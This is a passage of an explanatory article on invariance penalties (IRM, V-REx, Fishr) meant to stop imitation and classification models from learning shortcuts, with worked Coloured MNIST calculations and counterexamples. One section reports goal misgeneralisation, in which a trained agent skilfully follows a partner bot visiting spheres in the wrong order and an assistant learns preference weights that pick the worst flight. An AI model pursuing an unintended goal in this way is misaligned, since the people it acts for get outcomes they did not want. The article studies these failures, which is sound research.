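# Invariance penalties against shortcut learning in imitation policies

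## Shortcuts, imitation and the idea of an invariant predictor

An invariance penalty is an extra term in a machine-learning model's loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. The term grows when the model relies on relationships that differ between sets of training data gathered under different conditions. Researchers devised such penalties for prediction problems such as classifying images, and later tried them in imitation learning, where a robot, a vehicle or a game-playing program learns a task from recorded demonstrations. In both fields, training data usually contain cues that accompany the right answer without determining it, and a model that depends on such a cue can fail badly when conditions change. A system that acts can fail by skilfully carrying out a task other than the intended one.

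### Behaviour cloning

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The simplest way to get one from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as plain supervised learning. The demonstrations become a list of pairs, each an observation and the action the demonstrator took, and training fits a model that predicts the action from the observation. When the actions are discrete (left, right, stop), the usual loss, as Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) write it in *Ratatouille*, a paper on robots that move among pedestrians, is

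$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi(a\mid o)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ an observation, $a$ the demonstrator's action, and $\pi(a\mid o)$ the probability that the policy gives to that action. The loss on a pair is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and rises to 2.3 when it is 0.1. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted action and the demonstrated one. *Point Policy* (2025) notes that maximising likelihood becomes squared-error regression when the policy's output is a normal distribution of fixed variance.

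Neither loss contains the demonstrator's reasons. Suppose a driver brakes at red lights, and the camera recording the demonstration is inside the cab, where it also films a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the brake is on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) uses this example, as does *GABRIL* (2025), which proposes a remedy based on where the human expert looks. The indicator is lit every time the driver brakes, so "brake when the indicator is on" fits the recordings as well as "brake when the traffic light is red". *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the difference in symbols. $P(\text{brake}\mid\text{indicator on})$ is very high, but $P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{indicator on}))$, the probability of braking when someone switches the indicator on by hand, equals the ordinary probability of braking, which is low.

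A policy that has learned the indicator rule has a low training error and, as *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* points out, may also do well on held-out recordings of the same driver. The problem appears when the policy drives, because the indicator then responds to the policy's own actions. The policy waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only when the car brakes.

### Shortcuts and three kinds of shift

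*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups this failure with many similar ones under the name "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from different conditions. The input a shortcut relies on is a spurious feature, which predicts the correct answer in training but does not determine it.

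In a toy demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed this pattern, but dropped to random guessing when the positions no longer matched it. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would choose shape, but nothing in the training set favours it, and the network learned to use location. Larger datasets do not reliably fix this problem, because the extra data tends to contain the same cue. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from several hospitals, which had learned to recognise the hospital (by a metal token on the scan, for instance) and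 used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

How much harm a shortcut does depends on what changes between training and use. Under covariate shift, only the inputs change. A car trained by day and driven at night receives unfamiliar images, but the right response to each scene stays the same. Under concept shift, the relation between input and action changes. A car trained in France and driven in Britain has to drive on the other side of an empty road that looks the same, and no choice of features from the French data would have kept it from driving on the wrong side.

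Shortcuts are most vulnerable to a change in the correlation between two inputs. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a classifier trained on images in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in the desert. It has seen both cows and sandy landscapes, but it fails on a cow standing on a beach because the animal and the background are no longer paired as they usually were in training. The categories of shift overlap somewhat. If the label depends on the animal alone, the beach is formally a case of covariate shift. If the cue is a consequence of the action, as the dashboard indicator is, a broken bulb changes what the camera image as a whole implies about braking, although the driver brakes exactly as before.

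### Environments and what stays constant across them

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the data and minimises the average loss. Pooling throws something away. Arjovsky and colleagues point to a standard collection of handwritten digits whose originals came from different writers under different conditions; the popular version, MNIST, mixes the writers evenly between training and test sets, and with that goes the information about which patterns hold for every writer. They propose to keep the sources apart. An environment, in this sense, is a set of training data gathered under one set of conditions (a site, a camera, a demonstrator) and labelled as such. Each environment $e$ has its own distribution $P^e$, and a policy has a risk in each, which is its expected loss there:

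$$R^e(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim P^e}\left[\ell(\pi(o),a)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is whichever loss behaviour cloning uses. The aim is a low risk in the worst environment the system might ever meet, including those that nobody has sampled.

Getting from a few training environments to that much larger set takes an assumption. Write $z$ for the intended features of an observation (the traffic light) and $c$ for the spurious ones (the indicator). The invariance assumption is that

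$$P^{e}(a\mid z)=P^{e'}(a\mid z)\quad\text{for every pair of environments } e, e'$$

while $P^{e}(a\mid c)$ differs between at least some of them. If pasture surrounds 80% of the cows in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference gives the background away. Both halves of the assumption are needed, and experimenters often have to supply the second half themselves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, states the dependence openly and builds its training sets so that the strength of each spurious correlation varies between environments.

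Arjovsky and colleagues give an example small enough to compute. A variable $X_1$ causes the target $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

- $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise. The variance of $X_1$ and the variance of this noise are both 10 in the first environment and both 20 in the second.
- $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1 in both environments.

A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of exactly 1 in each environment. A regression on $X_2$ alone gives about 0.95 in the first environment and 0.98 in the second. With both inputs, the weight on $X_2$ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second, and the weight on $X_1$ is close to zero. The regression on both inputs is also much more accurate in training, with a squared error of roughly 0.9 in the first environment against 10 for $X_1$ alone, because $X_2$ contains information about the noise in $Y$ that the causes of $Y$ do not. Ordinary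 training will therefore select the shortcut over the intended rule. If something sets $X_2$ to a million in a new environment, the same predictor will be off by hundreds of thousands. The only sign that $X_1$ is the input to trust is that its coefficient, when it is used alone, stays constant across environments.

The dashboard indicator plays the role of $X_2$ and shows how the assumption can fail. If the indicator works perfectly in every car of the fleet, it predicts braking equally well in all of them, so comparing cars will not reveal that it is a shortcut.

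The assumption comes from invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They start from a known property of causal models, which earlier authors had discussed as "autonomy" or "modularity". The distribution of a target given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variables other than the target. They use this property to search for the causes. For each subset of the measured variables, the method tests whether the target's relation to that subset is the same in all environments. It then keeps only the variables common to all the subsets that pass, which limits the chance of naming a false cause to a level fixed in advance. If the environments do not differ, even the wrong subsets can pass, and the method cannot identify the causes. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann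 and Meinshausen* (2016), a comment written for the Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, adds a more general worry about causal discovery, that analysts can rarely check from the data at hand whether the output deserves trust. Arjovsky and colleagues object that the method presupposes variables with a causal meaning, which pixels lack, and that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), instead looks for a learned representation on top of which one predictor is optimal in every environment.

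In imitation learning the target is the demonstrator's action, so the ban on intervening on the target requires all demonstrators to follow the same rule. This is a strong requirement, since two drivers who see the same amber light may well act differently. If each driver is an environment, even the intended feature then fails the test of constancy. Arjovsky and colleagues relax the condition a little by requiring, for common losses, only that the average target given the features be equal across environments. This would allow drivers to differ in how consistent they are, but not in how cautious they are.

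### Competence and the wrong goal

A policy that fails under new conditions may simply stop working, or it may work well at something else. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the second kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system in a new setting keeps the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits a different goal instead. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the model need not represent a goal. They define capability more loosely, suggesting provisionally that a system has a capability if a little further tuning would bring it out.

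Their leading example is an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, a partner bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The experimenters then substituted a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, avoiding obstacles skilfully but incurring repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of competence did less harm than following the wrong bot. An agent that does nothing or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this world, whereas the agent that followed the wrong bot scored well below zero.

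A shortcut can lead to either outcome, depending largely on what happens to the cue. If the cue disappears or loses its meaning, the policy has nothing useful to act on, so the car fails to brake when the indicator stays dark, and the star-and-moon network guesses. If the cue remains but now leads somewhere else, as the partner bot did, the policy acts as skilfully as before but towards the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues also treat image shortcuts as misgeneralised goals, so that a skin-lesion classifier that responds to rulers in the photograph has the goal of detecting rulers. This stretches the idea rather far, since nearly every shortcut would then qualify. The distinction is more meaningful for policies, which can visibly keep their ability to steer, grasp or dodge while the purpose of those actions changes.

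Training performance alone cannot show which rule a policy has learned. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from two of a customer's past choices. Both times she chose a non-stop night flight over two flights that each had a stop. Her real preferences put a weight of −1 on cost, −5 on stops and −3 on flying at night. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain both choices equally well, but an assistant that has learned them picks the worst flight for her from the next list. The feedback was accurate but compatible with too many goals, and which of them a model learns depends on the biases of the training method and on chance. Another hundred choices of the same kind would not distinguish between the two sets of weights, but a single choice between a day flight and a night flight with the same price and number of stops would rule out the mistaken weight on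 night travel.

An invariance penalty is meant to find that kind of evidence in the differences between environments, without anyone having to name the cue. Whether we can learn anything about the pursuit of wrong goals from an experiment with such a penalty depends on four things: what the environments were, what the designers assumed to be constant across them, whether it was in fact constant in both the training data and the test conditions, and whether the penalty changed the training loss, the success rate, or the goal the policy pursued once the cue no longer matched the task.

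## Coloured digits: how the penalties work

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset with a shortcut whose strength they could set. Coloured MNIST takes the handwritten digits of MNIST and turns them into a two-way classification task. The recipe for each image has four steps:

1. Give the image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
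3. Copy the final label into a colour code, but flip the copy with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The digit's shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees with it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test. Both halves of the invariance assumption hold by construction. Like the dashboard indicator, colour is a consequence of the label, so it contains information about the random flips that the digit's shape does not. The design needs these flips because without them shape would predict the label perfectly, and ordinary training could in principle bring its loss to zero without using colour.

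Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, averaged over ten runs. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. An ideal invariant predictor, which reads every digit correctly and ignores colour, would score 75% in both, and a network that saw only greyscale images came close, with 73.5% and 73.0%. Random guessing gives 50%. The ordinarily trained network scored far below that in the test environment because it still gave the answers that the colours had indicated in training.

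### Why ordinary training selects colour

A smaller version of the task makes the choice easy to calculate. Write the label $y$, the colour $c$ and the shape $s$ each as $+1$ or $-1$, use squared loss, and consider a predictor that multiplies colour by a number $a$. Since $c^2=y^2=1$, its risk in environment $e$ is

$$R^e=\mathbb{E}\left[(ac-y)^2\right]=a^2-2a\,m_e+1,\qquad m_e=\mathbb{E}[cy]$$

Here $m_e$ is the share of images on which colour and label agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 0.8 in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and 0.6 in the one where it is right 80% of the time. The best multiplier in each environment is $m_e$, and the best for an equal mix of the two is 0.7. A colour predictor with a multiplier of 0.7 has a risk of 0.37 in the 90% environment and 0.65 in the 80% environment. For shape, $m_e$ is 0.5 in both environments, so the best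 multiplier is 0.5 and the risk is 0.75 in both.

Ordinary training minimises average risk, which is 0.51 for colour and 0.75 for shape, so it selects colour. If the model may use both inputs, least squares gives colour a weight of 0.60 and shape a weight of 0.29, for an average risk of 0.44. The sign of the prediction still follows colour on every image because the colour weight is larger. In the test environment, $m_e$ drops to $-0.8$ and the colour predictor's risk rises to 2.61. Always predicting 0 would give a risk of 1, and the shape predictor's risk stays at 0.75.

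### From two levels to one gradient

IRM splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an observation into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The requirement that one classifier be optimal in every environment then becomes a constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

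A colour-only representation fails the constraint because its best multiplier is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. Shape satisfies the constraint, with a best multiplier of 0.5 in both.

This objective is hard to optimise because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. One would have to train a classifier to completion in each environment to check a single representation, and repeat this after every small change to the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment.

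The obvious measure is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier, which for least squares is $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$. It turns out to be a poor guide. Suppose that the representation multiplies a spurious input by a number $k$, and that training is gradually bringing $k$ down to zero, as it should. The best classifier compensates by multiplying the same input by an ever larger number. The distance grows without limit as the representation approaches the right one, then jumps at exactly $k=0$. Removing the matrix inverse cures this. The quantity

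$$\left\|\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]\right\|^2$$

is smooth, and it equals zero exactly when $w$ is optimal.

A loophole remains. If training multiplies $\Phi$ by a small number and divides $w$ by the same number, every prediction stays the same but the penalty shrinks towards zero. The remedy is to hold $w$ fixed and train only $\Phi$. Any non-zero $w$ will serve, because the representation can absorb the difference, and Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear predictors a single number, $w=1$, is enough. $\Phi$ is then the whole predictor, and the penalty is, up to a constant, the squared derivative of the risk with respect to $w$. This gives the practical version, IRMv1:

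$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2\right]$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training may give up for invariance. The factor $w$ scales the predictor's output. If slightly increasing or decreasing $w$ would lower the loss in some environment, the output is wrongly scaled there and the penalty is positive.

In the small example the derivative is $2a(a-m_e)$. For the colour predictor it is $1.4\times(0.7-0.8)=-0.14$ in the 90% environment, where larger outputs would reduce the loss, and $1.4\times(0.7-0.6)=+0.14$ in the 80% environment, where smaller ones would. The squares add up to 0.0392. For the shape predictor both derivatives are zero. The IRMv1 objective is $1.02+0.0392\lambda$ for colour and 1.50 for shape at any $\lambda$, so colour has the lower objective until $\lambda$ reaches about 12. The 0.60/0.29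 mixture has a smaller penalty, and its objective stays below that of shape until $\lambda$ is about 44. Among all linear combinations of the two inputs, only the shape predictor of size 0.5 and the predictor that always answers 0 have zero penalty. This result depends on the amount of label noise. With cleaner labels, some mixtures that include colour also have zero penalty.

IRMv1 is a weaker test than the objective it came from, because it checks only whether rescaling the output would reduce the loss, while the original constraint compares $w$ with every classifier. A predictor that always outputs 0 passes, so only the ordinary loss term excludes it. The problem is also non-convex, so the outcome depends on where training starts. On Coloured MNIST, the trained network was only approximately invariant. For a given output, the probability of label 1 still differed somewhat between environments,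 mainly at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few images had such outputs to estimate the difference.

### Penalising unequal risks

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a penalty that needs no split into representation and classifier. V-REx adds the variance of the environments' risks to their sum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{e}R^e(\theta)+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}\left(\{R^1(\theta),\dots,R^m(\theta)\}\right)$$

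where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\beta$ for the penalty weight. For the colour predictor the risks of 0.37 and 0.65 lie 0.14 on either side of their mean, so the variance is 0.0196. The shape predictor's is zero. Shape becomes the better choice once $\beta$ exceeds about 24.5.

V-REx is based on the idea that future changes may resemble the differences between the training environments but be larger. This is exactly true in the example. Each ten-point fall in colour's reliability adds 0.28 to the colour predictor's risk, and extending this trend from 80% down to 10% gives 2.61, the risk in the test environment. If a model has equal risks in training, the trend is flat and the extrapolated risk stays the same. Moving from colour to shape increases the training loss, because it raises the risk in both environments. Minimising the loss in the worst training environment would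 not have led to shape either, since colour's worst risk, 0.65, is still below shape's 0.75. Krueger and colleagues found the same with real networks. Training for the worst case reached only 22.3% accuracy in the test environment, against 68.7% for V-REx.

Requiring equal risk across environments is cruder than requiring the same classifier to be best in each, because an environment can be harder for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. In the regression example with a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$, the correct predictor uses $X_1$ alone and has squared errors of 10 and 20, since the noise differs between environments. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero, but its V-REx variance is 25. The regression that relies on the shortcut $X_2$ has errors of 0.91 and 0.95, so it scores better on both terms of the V-REx objective. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx does poorly on tasks of this sort. Noise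 could easily differ between demonstrations too, for instance if one demonstrator is less consistent than another.

V-REx did better than IRM when the mix of inputs also differed between environments. Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Coloured MNIST that changed the balance of classes, digits or shades of colour, and tried 340 random settings of each method at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three variants respectively, so it was still unreliable. Krueger and colleagues also added spurious features to two simulated control tasks, where agents trained by reinforcement learning performed better with V-REx than with IRM or no penalty.

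### Matching gradients

Other penalties compare the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's own weights. If a network is learning one rule that holds everywhere, the data from each environment should push its weights in similar ways. Early methods compared only the average gradient of each environment, or skipped updates on which the averages disagreed. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) matches the variance of the gradients instead. It computes a gradient for each training example, takes the variance $v_e$ of these gradients for each weight within environment $e$, and penalises the squared distance between each $v_e$ and the mean over environments. In the small example, if we add a constant $b$ to the colour predictor's output, the gradient with respect to $b$ at $b=0$ is $2(ac-y)$. Its average is zero in both environments, so comparing averages finds no difference. Its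 variance is four times the risk, which comes to 1.48 in one environment and 2.60 in the other. For this one weight, Fishr amounts to V-REx with squared loss, and the paper proves the same for the constant term in a network's last layer. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. It weakens updates to weights whose gradients vary when the same logical problem is posed in mathematics, medicine, law and science.

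All the penalties described so far use the labels, which is necessary on this dataset. Red and green each make up about half the images in both training environments, so a penalty that compares only feature distributions detects no difference in colour between them. Ramé and colleagues say that a well-known feature-matching method fails on Coloured MNIST because it ignores the labels.

### What the networks had learned

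Ramé and colleagues reran the comparison with the original network and settings and added a test on greyscale digits. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | Training environments | Test, colour reversed | Test, colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |

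The last column is the most informative about learned goals. With colour removed, the ordinarily trained network classified 71% of the digits correctly, more than the IRM network did. It had learned to read shapes but let colour override them whenever colour was present, so its 14% accuracy under reversed colours did not reflect a lack of ability. In that respect it resembles the agent that followed the wrong bot. The penalties mainly changed which cue decided the answer. A test that only removed colour would have missed this difference and ranked ordinary training first.

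A network that ignored colour would have about the same accuracy in all three columns. IRM and V-REx still lose a few points when colour reverses. A version of Fishr applied only to the feature-extracting layers scored 65.6% in training and 73.8% in the test, which suggests that it overcorrected and used colour slightly in the opposite direction.

The scores also depend partly on information that a designer would not normally have. The penalty weight stays low until epoch 190 and then jumps to a large value. A grid search selected this schedule for IRM, and the other penalties reused it. Krueger and colleagues mark results in their own table as tuned on the test set. When they chose settings using only the training environments, ordinary training, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52% on a benchmark's version of the task. The dataset shows that the penalties can work with well-chosen settings,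 which is a weaker claim than the 17% and 67% in the original comparison might suggest.

### Colour that is equally reliable everywhere

In a variant of the small example, the only change is that colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both training environments. Colour is as reliable on average as before, and the test environment still reverses its correlation with the label.

| Predictor | Training risks | Derivatives at $w=1$ | V-REx variance | Test risk |
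|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (0.7), right 90% and 80% of the time | 0.37, 0.65 | −0.14, +0.14 | 0.0196 | 2.61 |
| Colour (0.7), right 85% of the time in both | 0.51, 0.51 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Shape (0.5), right 75% of the time in both | 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Colour no longer incurs a penalty. The IRMv1 objective is 1.02 for colour and 1.50 for shape at every value of $\lambda$, so no penalty weight can make shape the preferred choice. The mixture of colour and shape that ordinary training finds has no penalty either, and both methods leave it unchanged. Colour meets the penalties' criterion because its relation to the label is constant in the training data. The second half of the invariance assumption, that spurious features vary, has failed, but neither the training loss nor the size of the penalty reveals this. A penalty of zero could also mean that the model had found the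 intended rule.

When environments differ only slightly, the penalty becomes very small. If colour is right 84.5% of the time in one environment and 85.5% in the other, the gap is a tenth of the original and the penalty a hundredth. The $\lambda$ needed for shape to score better than colour rises from 12 to over 1,200. With 1,000 images in each environment, chance alone moves each measured rate by about one percentage point, so a one-point gap would be indistinguishable from noise.

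### Choosing environments

Pooling the original training environments and splitting the images at random into two halves creates the equal-reliability case, because colour then predicts the label correctly about 85% of the time in each half. Arjovsky and colleagues warn against random splits for this reason. They also warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy the relationship one wants to keep. For example, if a designer sorts the pooled images by colour and treats red and green as two environments, 94% of the red images showing a high digit have label 1, compared with only 35% of the green ones. Shape, the intended feature, now looks unstable, so a penalty would count against it.

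The number of environments needed depends on the assumptions. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models with $d$ inputs, where $d$ would be in the thousands for an image. It requires roughly $2d$ sufficiently different environments when the representation is a single number, and fewer when it has more dimensions. They have no comparable theorem for non-linear models, although two environments were enough on Coloured MNIST. Krueger and colleagues show that equal risks identify the causes in a linear model if the environments include three interventions on each input, each fixing it at a different value. Both results require the environments to disturb every input that could serve as a shortcut, including ones that nobody has thought of.

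Environments that reveal the colour shortcut may make the penalty less necessary. Suppose we add a third environment of the same size, with random colours, to the 85% case. The colour predictor's derivative there is 0.98, large enough for any penalty to detect. But ordinary least squares on the pooled data now gives colour a weight of 0.37 and shape a weight of 0.41, so the predicted sign follows shape even without a penalty. The penalty makes a difference when the revealing environment is small. If that environment supplies only 5% of the images, the pooled fit still follows colour, but the derivative there is as large as before and the penalty weights it equally with the others. This could be useful for imitation learning, since a few unusual demonstrations are easier to record than a balanced dataset.

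Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, gives the broadest recent defence of the idea in *Against All Likelihood*. He argues that a statement's high probability under a body of data is weak evidence that it is true. If a language model's training text repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model will assign that sentence a high probability, whereas people would believe it only if newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias agreed. He draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that an objective fact stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer or measuring method. On this view, a true account need not fit the data best. On Coloured MNIST, for example, the shape rule has a higher training loss than the colour rule, but only the shape rule still holds when the environment changes.

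The argument is a good reason to value stability over fit, but it depends heavily on what counts as "admissible". Lopez-Paz accepts that there is no general recipe for choosing environments. He follows Nozick in treating the choice as part of the inquiry, so that new facts suggest new transformations, which lead to more new facts. He also concedes that evidence that IRM outperforms ordinary training was limited, which he attributes partly to how little information a single label provides and partly to approximations such as IRMv1. As an alternative, he suggests having a language model answer one question from several perspectives and keeping what the answers have in common. He notes that one model's perspectives cannot expose an error that runs through its whole training text, which is the same weakness that environments have in the 85% case.

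He thinks the strongest counter-argument is that a large enough dataset will contain every correlation under every condition, making a separate principle of invariance unnecessary. He replies that the world keeps producing new conditions, so a deployed system will always meet some that its data lacked. The reply is sound, but it applies to the penalties too, because they can only compare recorded conditions. Someone has to cover or disconnect the dashboard indicator light and record a few more drives to expose it as a shortcut.

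## Counterexamples: when the penalty keeps the wrong feature

In the 85% version of Coloured MNIST, no penalty could identify colour as a shortcut because colour was equally reliable in every environment. A penalty can also leave a shortcut in place, or even strengthen it, when the spurious feature's reliability does vary between environments. Theorists have found several ways this happens, mostly in models small enough to solve exactly.

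### A mixture with zero penalty

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that IRMv1 fails in a version of the small colour-and-shape example with cleaner labels. Shape $s$ agrees with the label $y$ 90% of the time instead of 75%. Colour $c$ agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. IRMv1 fails even though shape is the better predictor in both training environments.

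Take a predictor $f=as+bc$ and write $m_e=\mathbb{E}[cy]$ as before, so that $m_e$ is 0.6 and 0.5 in the two training environments. With squared loss, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}[f^2]=\mathbb{E}[fy]$, which here means

$$a^2+b^2+1.6\,ab\,m_e=0.8\,a+b\,m_e$$

For this to hold at two different values of $m_e$, the terms that contain $m_e$ must cancel each other, so $1.6ab=b$. Setting $b=0$ gives either the shape predictor with $a=0.8$ or the predictor that always outputs 0. But $a=0.625$ also satisfies the equation, and the remaining terms then give $b=\pm0.33$. The resulting predictors use both shape and colour and have zero penalty in every environment, however reliable colour is there.

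| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss, colour right 80% | Loss, colour right 75% | Loss, colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Since the mixture and the shape predictor both have zero penalty, the ordinary loss term decides between them, and the mixture wins. As $\lambda$ grows, the solution moves smoothly from the ordinary one to the mixture, so a stronger penalty means more reliance on colour. Extra training environments do not help as long as colour is right more than 72% of the time in each. (The losses in the table are full squared errors, whereas Kamath and colleagues halve them. They also print 0.28 for ordinary training in the test environment where their own predictor gives 0.30, which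 does not affect the ranking.)

The original two-level constraint would have ruled out the mixture. When shape indicates label 1 and colour disagrees, the mixture outputs 0.29 in both environments, but the average label for such images is 0.38 in one and 0.50 in the other. A classifier free to adjust each output separately would therefore have different outputs in the two environments. IRMv1 instead tests only a common rescaling of all outputs, under which the errors at different outputs cancel.

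Repeating the algebra with other levels of label noise shows that the mixture exists only if shape is right more than about 85% of the time. In the original Coloured MNIST, shape is right only 75% of the time, so the heavy label noise that made ordinary training favour colour also prevented this failure in IRMv1. Data from careful demonstrators is likely to have little enough label noise that the failure can occur.

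The damage in this example is limited because all three predictors give an answer with the same sign as shape, so they classify 90% of the examples correctly in every environment. The weight on colour changes the size of the output. When colour disagrees with shape, a classifier becomes less confident, but a policy that outputs a braking force would brake at 0.29 instead of 0.80. The effect was also weaker in practice. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on the corresponding version of Coloured MNIST, with 100 random choices of settings, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss. A network that processed the greyscale image and the colour separately came closer to the predicted failure.

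Sampling error is also a problem. In a version with three environments where the derivatives had to be exactly zero, changing the agreement rates by half a percentage point or less left the always-zero predictor as the solution. A designer therefore has to choose a $\lambda$ large enough to remove the shortcut but small enough to tolerate noise in the measured rates, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

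### More spurious features than environments

One could blame these results on the gradient approximation. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that the original constraint has a problem of its own. In their model, each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, intended features $z$ and spurious features $c$:

$$z\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\nu_e,\ \tau_e^2 I),\qquad x=g(z,c)$$

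The model receives only the observation $x$, which mixes the two sets of features without losing information. The proportion of each label, the mixing function $g$ and the distribution of $z$ given the label are the same in every environment. Only the means $\nu_e$ and the variance $\tau_e^2$ of the spurious features vary. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so none of the failures comes from sampling error.

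Suppose $g$ and the learned representation are linear. If there are more training environments than spurious features, and the environments are not degenerate, every useful predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores $c$. If there are at most as many environments as spurious features, and the environments' means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses $c$ satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower training loss than the best predictor based on $z$, so the IRM solution uses the shortcut.

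In the proof, unstable cues combine into a stable one. Suppose two spurious features, colour and background, each have variance 1. Their means for label $+1$ are 0.9 and 0.3 in one environment, and 0.3 and 0.9 in the other. Using either cue alone would violate the constraint, but their sum has mean 1.2, variance 2 and a best weight of 1.2 in both environments. Adding the sum to the intended features therefore lowers the loss without violating the constraint. If both cues later reverse, the predictor is wrong in the same way as an ordinarily trained one. A third environment in which both means are 0.9 would rule out the sum and every other combination of the two cues.

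In general, each environment adds one equation on the weights of the combination, and there is one unknown weight per spurious feature. Once there are more equations than unknowns, only the empty combination satisfies them all. This sharpens the guarantee by Arjovsky and colleagues, which based the required number of environments on all the inputs and did not cover cases with fewer environments. It also fits their success on Coloured MNIST, which has two environments and one spurious feature, although its data are not Gaussian.

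A camera image has many incidental properties, and a demonstration dataset may come from only three or four sites, but only the properties that correlate with the action matter. If lighting, table colour and camera angle are the only cues in a robot's data, five suitable environments might be enough. However, counting the cues requires a list of them, and invariance penalties were appealing because they did not need one. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that if the spurious features together are predictive enough, a model can satisfy the constraint using them alone and still make fewer training errors than the intended rule.

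### Invariant only near the training data

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the typical spurious features of each training environment and label. They then construct a predictor that uses only the intended features $z$ inside these balls, which contain almost all the training data, and both $z$ and $c$ outside them, as an ordinarily trained predictor would.

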